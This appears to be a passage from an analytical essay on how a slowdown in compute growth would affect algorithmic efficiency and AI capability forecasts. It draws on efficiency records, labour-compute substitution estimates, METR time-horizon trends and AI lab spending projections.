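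However, if training runs stopped growing, labs could still adopt any new method that worked at the present size of their largest runs, including methods that fail in small experiments. They would lose only the automatic increase in gains from *existing* methods as runs grow. DeepSeek-V3's developers, for example, saved a great deal of compute in a large run, partly by using a mixture-of-experts design that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classifies as compute-dependent.

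Researchers don't yet know how much more efficiency can be gained at the current frontier scale, since few of them have access to training runs of that size and they haven't had it for long. Forethought points out that accepting scale dependence could therefore move a forecast of progress at constant compute in either direction. Past progress at constant compute looks slower than people thought, which favours a lower forecast. But each increase in scale may make new methods worthwhile, so past progress is also a less reliable guide to what researchers would find at today's scale.

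### Training GPT-2 again

The best available test is to fix a level of performance and measure how much the training compute needed to reach it falls over time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient benchmark because many people have trained models to match it. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so this comparison leaves out the largest scale-dependent change, the switch to that architecture.

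| Record | Period | Total gain | Gain a year | Hardware held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | about 700x | 2.5x | Yes |
| Cost of matching GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 600x | 2.5x | No |
| Operations needed, with data and model size fixed | 2019–2026 | about 30x | 1.6x | Not relevant |
| NanoGPT competition, training time | May 2024–March 2026 | 31x | 6.5x | Yes |

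Cunningham and colleagues use a 700-fold fall in the time a small training run takes as a simple example of algorithmic progress. METR (2026) gives the figure as 707x, from an estimate by Whitfill, and confirms that it compares training times on the same hardware. The figure includes changes that make the same operations run faster, such as less precise arithmetic, which modern chips process much more quickly. The number of operations fell by only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or roughly 30x to 40x over seven years, which leaves a factor of about 20 for faster execution. The 700-fold fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that small training runs have improved almost as fast as large ones.

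Faster execution is valuable to anyone paying for chips, but it isn't algorithmic efficiency in the sense used in compute-based forecasts. The possible gains are also limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Gundlach estimates a much smaller gain from faster execution, about 2.5x since 2019. His estimate depends on old prices and a guess at how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and he thinks the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

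The 600-fold fall in cost is a separate measurement that happens to give the same yearly rate. In a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy puts OpenAI's original training cost at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. He reached a higher score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. Much of that saving came from better and cheaper hardware. According to Gundlach, a dollar bought about ten times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019. Dividing the 600-fold fall by ten leaves a 60-fold gain, or 1.8x a year, which still includes gains from better training data and faster execution.

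Hardware was fixed in one of the two headline records, and neither record supports 2.5x a year for algorithmic efficiency. A rate of 1.6x to 1.7x is closer to what people have achieved at this scale. On a log scale, that is about half the rate implied by the 22,000-fold estimate. It also agrees with the LSTM experiments, which Gundlach interpolates to 10^18 FLOP to get 1.58x a year for 2012 to 2023, though he calls the match suspiciously close.

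The two sources agree less well for the years they both cover. The experiments imply a gain of only 2.85x between 2019 and 2023, while the 1.6x rate would give almost 7x. Gundlach suspects that his team missed some innovations and that some of the competition's techniques don't work in larger models. When people applied the improvements to a model of GPT-2's full size, 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million.

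The NanoGPT competition is an imperfect example of what redirected research could achieve. Its entrants can't use more chips or a larger model, and in 22 months they cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a speedup of 6.5x a year, which would be faster than almost any estimate for the frontier. But they started with a recipe close to the one from 2019, so they could adopt five years of other people's discoveries at once.

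METR sorted the competition's 77 records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented for the competition 1.6x, or about 1.3x a year. Invention became more common once entrants had caught up, with new ideas behind a third of the records after January 2025 compared with one of the first twenty. The classification was partly automated, and adaptations can involve a good deal of original work, so 1.3x probably understates the entrants' own contribution.

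These results mildly support the redirected-research argument. Small training runs kept getting more efficient through years when the leading labs were mostly interested in large ones, and a determined group of outsiders found further improvements at little cost. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% reduction in training time takes about $2,500 of labour. At that rate, halving the training time again would take about 70 such reductions and cost around $175,000, a very small sum for a leading lab.

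But most of the gain came from techniques that researchers had developed elsewhere, often for larger models. If work on large models slowed, there would be fewer new techniques to adopt. The records also can't show how much faster than 1.6x a year progress would be if a major lab put its full effort into small-scale efficiency.

Some small-scale research also helps large models. One of the competition's early entrants introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. A lab with limited compute could look for more such innovations, though it would still need some large runs to learn which ones work on large models.

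## Whether algorithm research needs ever more compute

Finding an innovation can take much less compute than using it. The Transformer's largest savings appear in large training runs, but its inventors developed it on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress more if researchers needed ever larger experiments to make such discoveries.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

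*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett, who works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who applied Hanson's argument to deep learning, listed the methods that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used. For each method, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model the researchers had trained, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

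The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The entry that took the most compute, a 2024 method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 entries took almost no operations. Most of those nine are faster ways to do the same calculations, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that they work. Some still need a lot of hardware to test, in one case the equivalent of almost 500 H100s.

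Without those nine, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1x a year. Both grew faster than chip price-performance, so researchers were spending more money on each innovation.

That doesn't show that researchers needed more compute, because those with bigger budgets tend to run bigger experiments whether or not smaller ones would be enough. Compute for the largest training runs also grew faster than compute for innovations, at about 5x a year since 2020. At those rates, the compute used for a typical innovation falls about 30-fold in five years relative to the largest run. The median 2024 entry in the catalogue took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 80 to 400 times as much to train GPT-4o.

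Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks this method overstates the harm from caps, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

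But the share that fits under the cap changes a lot over time. The table uses a cap of 10^21 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-2.

| Date of the innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number that took less than 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 |
| 2020–2023 | 18 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

A cap that allowed most of the older innovations would have blocked all of the newest ones. Some of this trend may come from how Barnett chose the innovations. Five of the eight from 2024 are DeepSeek's own, and DeepSeek had enough compute that it didn't need to keep its tests small. Ideas from other researchers that took little compute to develop may also take longer to reach a major model. Even so, "about half" is probably too optimistic for a cap that started now.

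The two caps also block different innovations. At least six of the 18 that fit under 10^21 FLOP needed more hardware than eight H100s. But most of those six are ways to spread a training run over many chips, which a developer with only eight would have little use for. The hardware result is also weaker, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations and for none from 2024.

A slowdown in compute growth would be far milder than either cap. If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The largest data center already had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in mid-2026, so a leading developer could run many such projects at once. On this evidence, a slowdown is unlikely to prevent a typical experiment, though it could reduce the number a developer can run.

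### Whether the expensive innovations matter more

Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, although some save far more compute than others. If the innovations that took the most compute to develop also saved the most, losing half the list could mean losing nearly all the progress. He leaves this question to future work, but the LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough answer.

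They attributed 72% of the logarithmic gain between 2012 and 2023 to the Transformer and 16% to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text. The Transformer is among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute to develop. The Chinchilla rule took more than most, about 10^23 FLOP, because its developers had to train many models of different sizes to find it. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would therefore have allowed the most valuable innovation and blocked the second most valuable, at least in the form its developers used. By this measure, counting innovations equally overstates the harm a cap would have done.

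This evidence depends almost entirely on one discovery, so it is weak evidence of how much compute the next discovery of that importance would need. It also leaves out post-training, which may now account for a large part of algorithmic progress.

The catalogue's more serious omission is failed research. Its experiments took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Using the range of chip prices and utilisation rates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), they would cost about $2 million to $8 million. OpenAI alone spent around $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute, excluding the final training of released models.

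The published experiments therefore account for very little of the compute a leading lab uses. The rest must include failed ideas, tests of whether promising methods still work at larger scales, and work that has little to do with new algorithms. Barnett acknowledges that papers leave out failures and that later validation can take much more compute than the original research. If researchers have to try a hundred ideas to find a good one, the compute used in the successful experiment understates how much the discovery required.

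### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A lab that can't afford more experiments might hire more people to plan them better. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute measures how well that would work. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping unless compute grows too. If it is zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

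Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other.

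Their first estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This lowers the estimate to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments near-perfect complements.

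A made-up lab shows how the same history can support both answers.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that one researcher's salary would buy | 1 | 10 |
| Research compute per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Compute in a frontier-sized experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Frontier-sized experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier-sized experiments that one salary would buy | 1 | 0.1 |

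Compute became ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and the lab used 100 times as much of it per researcher, a very strong response to the price, with an elasticity of 2. But each frontier-sized experiment also needed 100 times as much compute, so experiments became ten times more expensive relative to salaries. The lab still ran the same number per researcher, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

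So the answer depends on whether researchers need frontier-sized experiments, and the spending data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates, but they point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the first estimate. Doing so changed that estimate completely, which is a reason to distrust it.

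The second estimate has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments at each lab constant, which makes it hard to learn how labs trade experiments against staff. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

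The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. A value of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements, but it is too close to 1 to be sure. The frontier-experiment estimate stays near or below zero in all of the paper's checks, but most of those checks keep the same assumption about research compute.

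Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a lab could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

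### Davidson's argument against a compute bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers an extreme case in which AI systems provide almost unlimited research labour while compute stays constant. Sceptics argue that progress would soon hit a ceiling, citing estimates from other industries of how easily one input can substitute for another. The table shows the ceiling for several degrees of substitutability, assuming that labour and compute currently have equal weight.

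| Elasticity of substitution | Source of the value | Greatest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier-sized experiments | None |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | About 6x |
| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | About 32x |
| 1 | High end of Davidson's range | No limit |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | No limit |

Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible. With abundant labour, a lab could design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop the failures early and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. Economists have also mostly measured substitution between labour and capital where the ratio of the two varied by about a factor of two, and where firms had more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress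 would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

These are good reasons not to borrow a number from manufacturing, but they don't show what the right number for AI is. Davidson's range comes from his own judgement and conversations with researchers. The ceilings also depend on the assumption of equal weight. If labs already have more chips than their researchers can use well, extra labour would help more than the table suggests, and if they are short of compute, it would help less.

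His argument about the size of experiments matters more for an ordinary compute slowdown. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Algorithmic progress therefore makes possible some of the extra experiments that further progress needs. Whitfill and Wu point out, in explaining their second model, that this doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms also let the lab train a more capable frontier model with the same compute.

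Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

This is strong evidence against fixed proportions but weaker evidence against a looser dependence on compute, because estimates of algorithmic progress are so imprecise that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed. Labs also hired many more researchers over those years, which may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

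Researchers may also have become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as one at full scale, a lab can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their model but hold it constant. If it rises, a lab can keep making discoveries while its experiments shrink relative to its largest models. Barnett's catalogue suggests this has been happening, at least for published pretraining research. The trend would be harder to sustain if more of the remaining innovations fail in small experiments, as some scale-dependent ones do.

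Even if Davidson is right, a compute slowdown would still slow algorithmic progress. The top of his range, an elasticity of 1, matches the earlier equal-weight example, in which halving compute growth alone cut efficiency growth from 3x to about 2.3x a year. Because there is no ceiling, additional labour could make up the difference, but only if enough were supplied. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when they include labour, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

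Davidson's overall forecast is also fairly cautious. He gives a 10–40% chance that automated research could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

### How much of a lab's compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

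| Company | Research and development compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77–90% is often called experimental compute, but it also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year, and Epoch had to guess how the company had spread its research costs over time. These percentages are shares of spending. The experimental share of computing operations is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

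The large share does show that labs consider this work worth paying for. A lab that spends its money well will buy compute until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of labour. The split in spending between the two is then a rough guide to their weights in the idea-production equation. Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on labour and two thirds on compute, the slowdown described above would reduce efficiency growth from 3x to about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.3x for equal weights and 1.7x for full coupling.

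That calculation works only for fairly small changes. We can't tell from the present split how well a lab would cope if compute became much scarcer, because a lab can spend two thirds of its budget on something it could replace. Supermarkets, for example, spend a lot on cashiers, and many have replaced some of them with machines.

Given this split, a lab could move little compute into experiments during a slowdown. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else. A lab that protected the growth of its final training runs, however, would soon have to make deep cuts to its experiments. If its total research and development compute stopped growing, but its final runs started at a tenth of the total and kept growing 5x a year, those runs would take half of the total after one year and all of it after about 17 months.

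OpenAI's budgets have so far grown quickly enough that the company has not had to make this choice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though that also covers running models for customers.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Final training runs and research budgets don't always grow together. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. The total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

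Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found the new reasoning techniques to be a better use of its compute. In its illustration, a lab using them could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and still get the same performance. These are round numbers based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

The comparison suggests that a lab can make considerable algorithmic progress without larger final training runs. It also casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is a constant fraction of training compute, since research compute apparently rose while training compute fell. This happened just after the period their data cover, but similar changes in earlier years would have distorted both their estimates.

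It is harder to say whether the larger research budget was necessary. Epoch thinks OpenAI would have needed more experiments, more time and more high-quality training data to use the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5. A shortage of compute for experiments would support the view that algorithmic progress is coupled to compute, whereas more researchers might have fixed a shortage of time or data. Outsiders can't tell which limit mattered most. The comparison also doesn't show how much worse GPT-5 would have been if OpenAI's research budget had stayed at $5 billion.

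## What a compute slowdown would do to a capability forecast

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about 80% in the year it released GPT-5, so GPT-5 can't show what happens when compute growth slows. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a model to forecast the effect of a slowdown. It converts a forecast of compute into a forecast of the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure to express AI capabilities in terms of human working time.

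### From compute growth to time horizons

The model starts from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's total research and development compute, which covers training and experiments but not running models for customers, also grew at a steady rate.

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

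Y = F(A × C)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F can be any smooth function. With growth rates in logarithms, it follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation is the idea-production equation without labour, so experimental compute is the only research input. Once algorithmic progress settles at its steady pace, it grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If the developer always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total. Substituting gives

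growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

At OpenAI, compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier on compute growth should be close to 1. Separate estimates of its parts, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, give 0.89. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year. If compute growth halved, the horizon would grow 1.8x a year and double every 14 months.

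### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is that compute is the only research input, which leaves out labour. Under this assumption, AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress however good they become, so the model rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider the model accurate only if compute is the main bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

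The assumption of a fixed split between training and experiments is easier to relax. If total compute stopped growing, a developer could give final training runs a larger share of it, and capability would keep growing for a while, until too little compute was left for experiments.

The two steady trends don't show that compute drives algorithms. If algorithms had improved 3x a year for reasons unrelated to compute, horizons would have grown just as steadily. The prediction that a compute slowdown halves progress therefore comes from the second equation, an assumption about how research works that has little support from the historical fit.

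### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, then for models that share the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks.

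The researchers had 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope shared by all the combinations explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta training every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, regardless of size.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models fall slightly below the line. A curve that flattens with scale explains 97% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

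The test also covers only the first equation. Every model in a family uses the same algorithms, so comparing the models can't show whether extra experimental compute leads to better algorithms. Someone who thinks algorithms improve independently of compute would expect the same straight lines.

### The forecast of a one-month horizon in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of OpenAI's compute on the company's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

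The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it is further from a given milestone when the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves, the remaining growth takes twice as long, so a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year and one that was five years away is delayed by five.

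Flattening returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve instead of the straight line, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns flatten.

### Why adding researchers changes little

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues put human labour back into the second equation with about two thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% without labour.

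Labour makes so little difference partly because it affects only algorithms. Larger training runs still improve models directly, and a slowdown removes half of that contribution whatever happens to staffing. The other reason is that OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6x a year. If compute grew 4x a year over the same period, hiring supplied about a seventh of the growth in time horizons. Protecting that seventh doesn't help much. (With compute at 4x, their numbers give a cut of about 43%, so the 45% is approximate.)

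The result depends on counting only human labour. If AI systems made effective research labour grow 5x a year instead of 1.6x, with the other numbers unchanged, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about a third. A forecaster who expects AI to do much of the research should therefore not take the 45% as evidence that labour is unimportant.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher surveyed was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. A company whose compute grows 3x a year would regain that much in about four months. By this measure, the agents would make up for only a few months of lost compute growth, and they would have to keep improving to offset a slowdown that lasted for years.

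### OpenAI's spending plans since the forecast

The article that supplied the model's compute projections had "$350 billion" in its headline, but later figures are much higher. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* later reported a rise to $750 billion, and a July presentation gave $856 billion. Stan warns that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from the broader definition.

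An analyst at Bernstein, an investment research firm, added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got a lower estimate of $614 billion by 2030, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The analyst expected yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031 and noted that delays or cancellations could reduce the total.

The model depends on the growth rate. The table assumes that spending starts from the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed for 2026, grows at a constant rate to 2030 and adds up to the reported total. It also assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year.

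| Projection | Total, 2026–2030 | Growth in spending a year | Growth in compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed contracts | $614 billion | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| Reported by Mint | $750 billion | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| July presentation | $856 billion | 1.6x | 2.5x |

OpenAI's compute spending has recently grown 3x a year, which gives compute growth of about 4.5x, so every row is still a large slowdown. The February plan cuts the logarithmic growth rate by about half, and the July plan by about 40%. An extra $256 billion makes less difference than it seems because most of it comes late and pays for only slightly faster growth.

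These totals also include running models for customers, but the forecasting model needs figures for research compute. The only yearly figures for research are second-hand. A press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* says that OpenAI expects to spend just over $25 billion on training in 2026, $121 billion on research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less in 2030. If that is right, research spending grows about 2.2x a year until 2028 and then stops growing. The report used lower revenue projections than the July presentation, so OpenAI may have since raised its research spending projections too.

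OpenAI would also have to find the money. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. OpenAI's plans depend on revenue rising from $36 billion to $350 billion over four years and on investors covering the shortfall.

### Faster horizons without faster compute

The forecast's dates are outdated for a different reason. Since 2024, time horizons have grown much faster than the model's steady trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 update, puts the growth at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from roughly 3x a year before 2024. METR published another update in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the same doubling time and a horizon of about one working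 week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another forum post, calculated that the seven-month trend would reach one working month (167 hours) at the end of 2029. Projected back to November 2026, that trend gives a horizon of about four hours. The reported one-week horizon is roughly ten times longer.

A one-month horizon is only two doublings away from a one-week horizon. Even if each doubling took 14 months from now on, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2029, about four years before the model's slowdown forecast of 2033. That forecast is therefore probably wrong even if compute growth slows, although the proportional link between compute and capability could still be right.

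If that link held, compute growth should have sped up as well. The growth rate of time horizons nearly doubled on a logarithmic scale, so compute growth of 4x a year would have had to rise to about 15x. The public data show no sign of this. Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at about 5x a year since 2020, and growth in chip sales slowed after 2023. Outside estimates of training compute for recent models are poor, but it is hard to believe they are wrong by enough to miss two years of 15x growth.

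One explanation is that in 2024 developers began to use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which started from a very small base and so could grow far faster than total training compute. Daniel Kokotajlo leans towards this view in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, partly because progress sped up on other benchmarks too. He expected growth to fall back towards its old rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the reported 3.6 months is right, the slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026.

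If this explanation is right, the developers found a large one-off gain, and the model could work again once that gain was used up. Its forecasts would still have been wrong for at least two years.

The other explanation is AI labour, which the model excludes. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the faster growth was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" and attributed most of it to AI.

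This is the best evidence so far that algorithmic progress can speed up without faster growth in training runs. It is weaker evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in experimental compute, the input that matters in the second equation. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing 4x a year, and the quoted finding doesn't rule out an acceleration in the experimental part.

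Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and that the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. On public models alone, a single jump with Claude Mythos could explain the apparent acceleration.

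Neither explanation fits easily into the model's first equation. With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing 4x a year, a horizon that grows 10x a year implies that algorithms improve about 40x a year, which is above nearly all published estimates. It seems more likely that γ has risen, for example because reinforcement learning on coding problems helps with the kind of task METR uses. In that case γ isn't constant, and a value estimated from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 is a poor guide to current models.

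### How well anyone can measure a week-long horizon

The reported acceleration is only as reliable as the longest tasks in METR's collection, which are few. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. But METR estimated how long these would take people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any error in those estimates would carry directly into the time horizon.

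In the AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo lists other problems with METR's horizon measurements. The people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, so an hour may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. The curve METR fits can also give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks. He thinks these problems probably make little difference in practice. He was more worried that METR would have to stop, because building and timing tasks gets exponentially more expensive as they get longer.

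Horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, compared with a week on METR's tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes more judgment than its automatically scored tasks, its staff found none of the results useful.

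The gap between the two horizons matters less for a forecast if both grow at the same rate. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the length they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. This is faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months, though it doesn't establish a doubling time of 3.6 months.

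In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and finds that the horizon for real work at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and 80% success is a stricter test. But a forecaster who cares about unsupervised research should probably give the stricter test more weight.

### How the AI Futures Project treats slower inputs

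The AI Futures Project also starts from METR's trend and expects research inputs to grow more slowly, because of limits on chips, investment, energy and recruiting. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues, it counts labour among those inputs and allows AI to add to that labour.

Its December 2025 update shows how much each change moved the forecast. With median settings and horizons that grew faster than exponentially, the project's older forecast had put a "superhuman coder" (an AI system far more productive than a leading company's whole programming staff) in January 2027. The new forecast was December 2031, five years later. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the difference. Including experimental compute as an input, which the old model had left out, added another year. Expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives added two, and changes to other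 settings added about one.

A compute slowdown therefore matters in this model, but less than how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier. In its first update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which leaves less time for a slowdown to have an effect.

Slower growth in compute and labour mostly affects the late end of the forecast range. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that because these inputs grow more slowly further into the future, any extra difficulty spreads the possible dates over many more years. With one forecaster's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding but a 90th percentile of 2062. If the milestone turns out to be harder than expected, developers have to make the extra progress while compute and labour are growing slowly.

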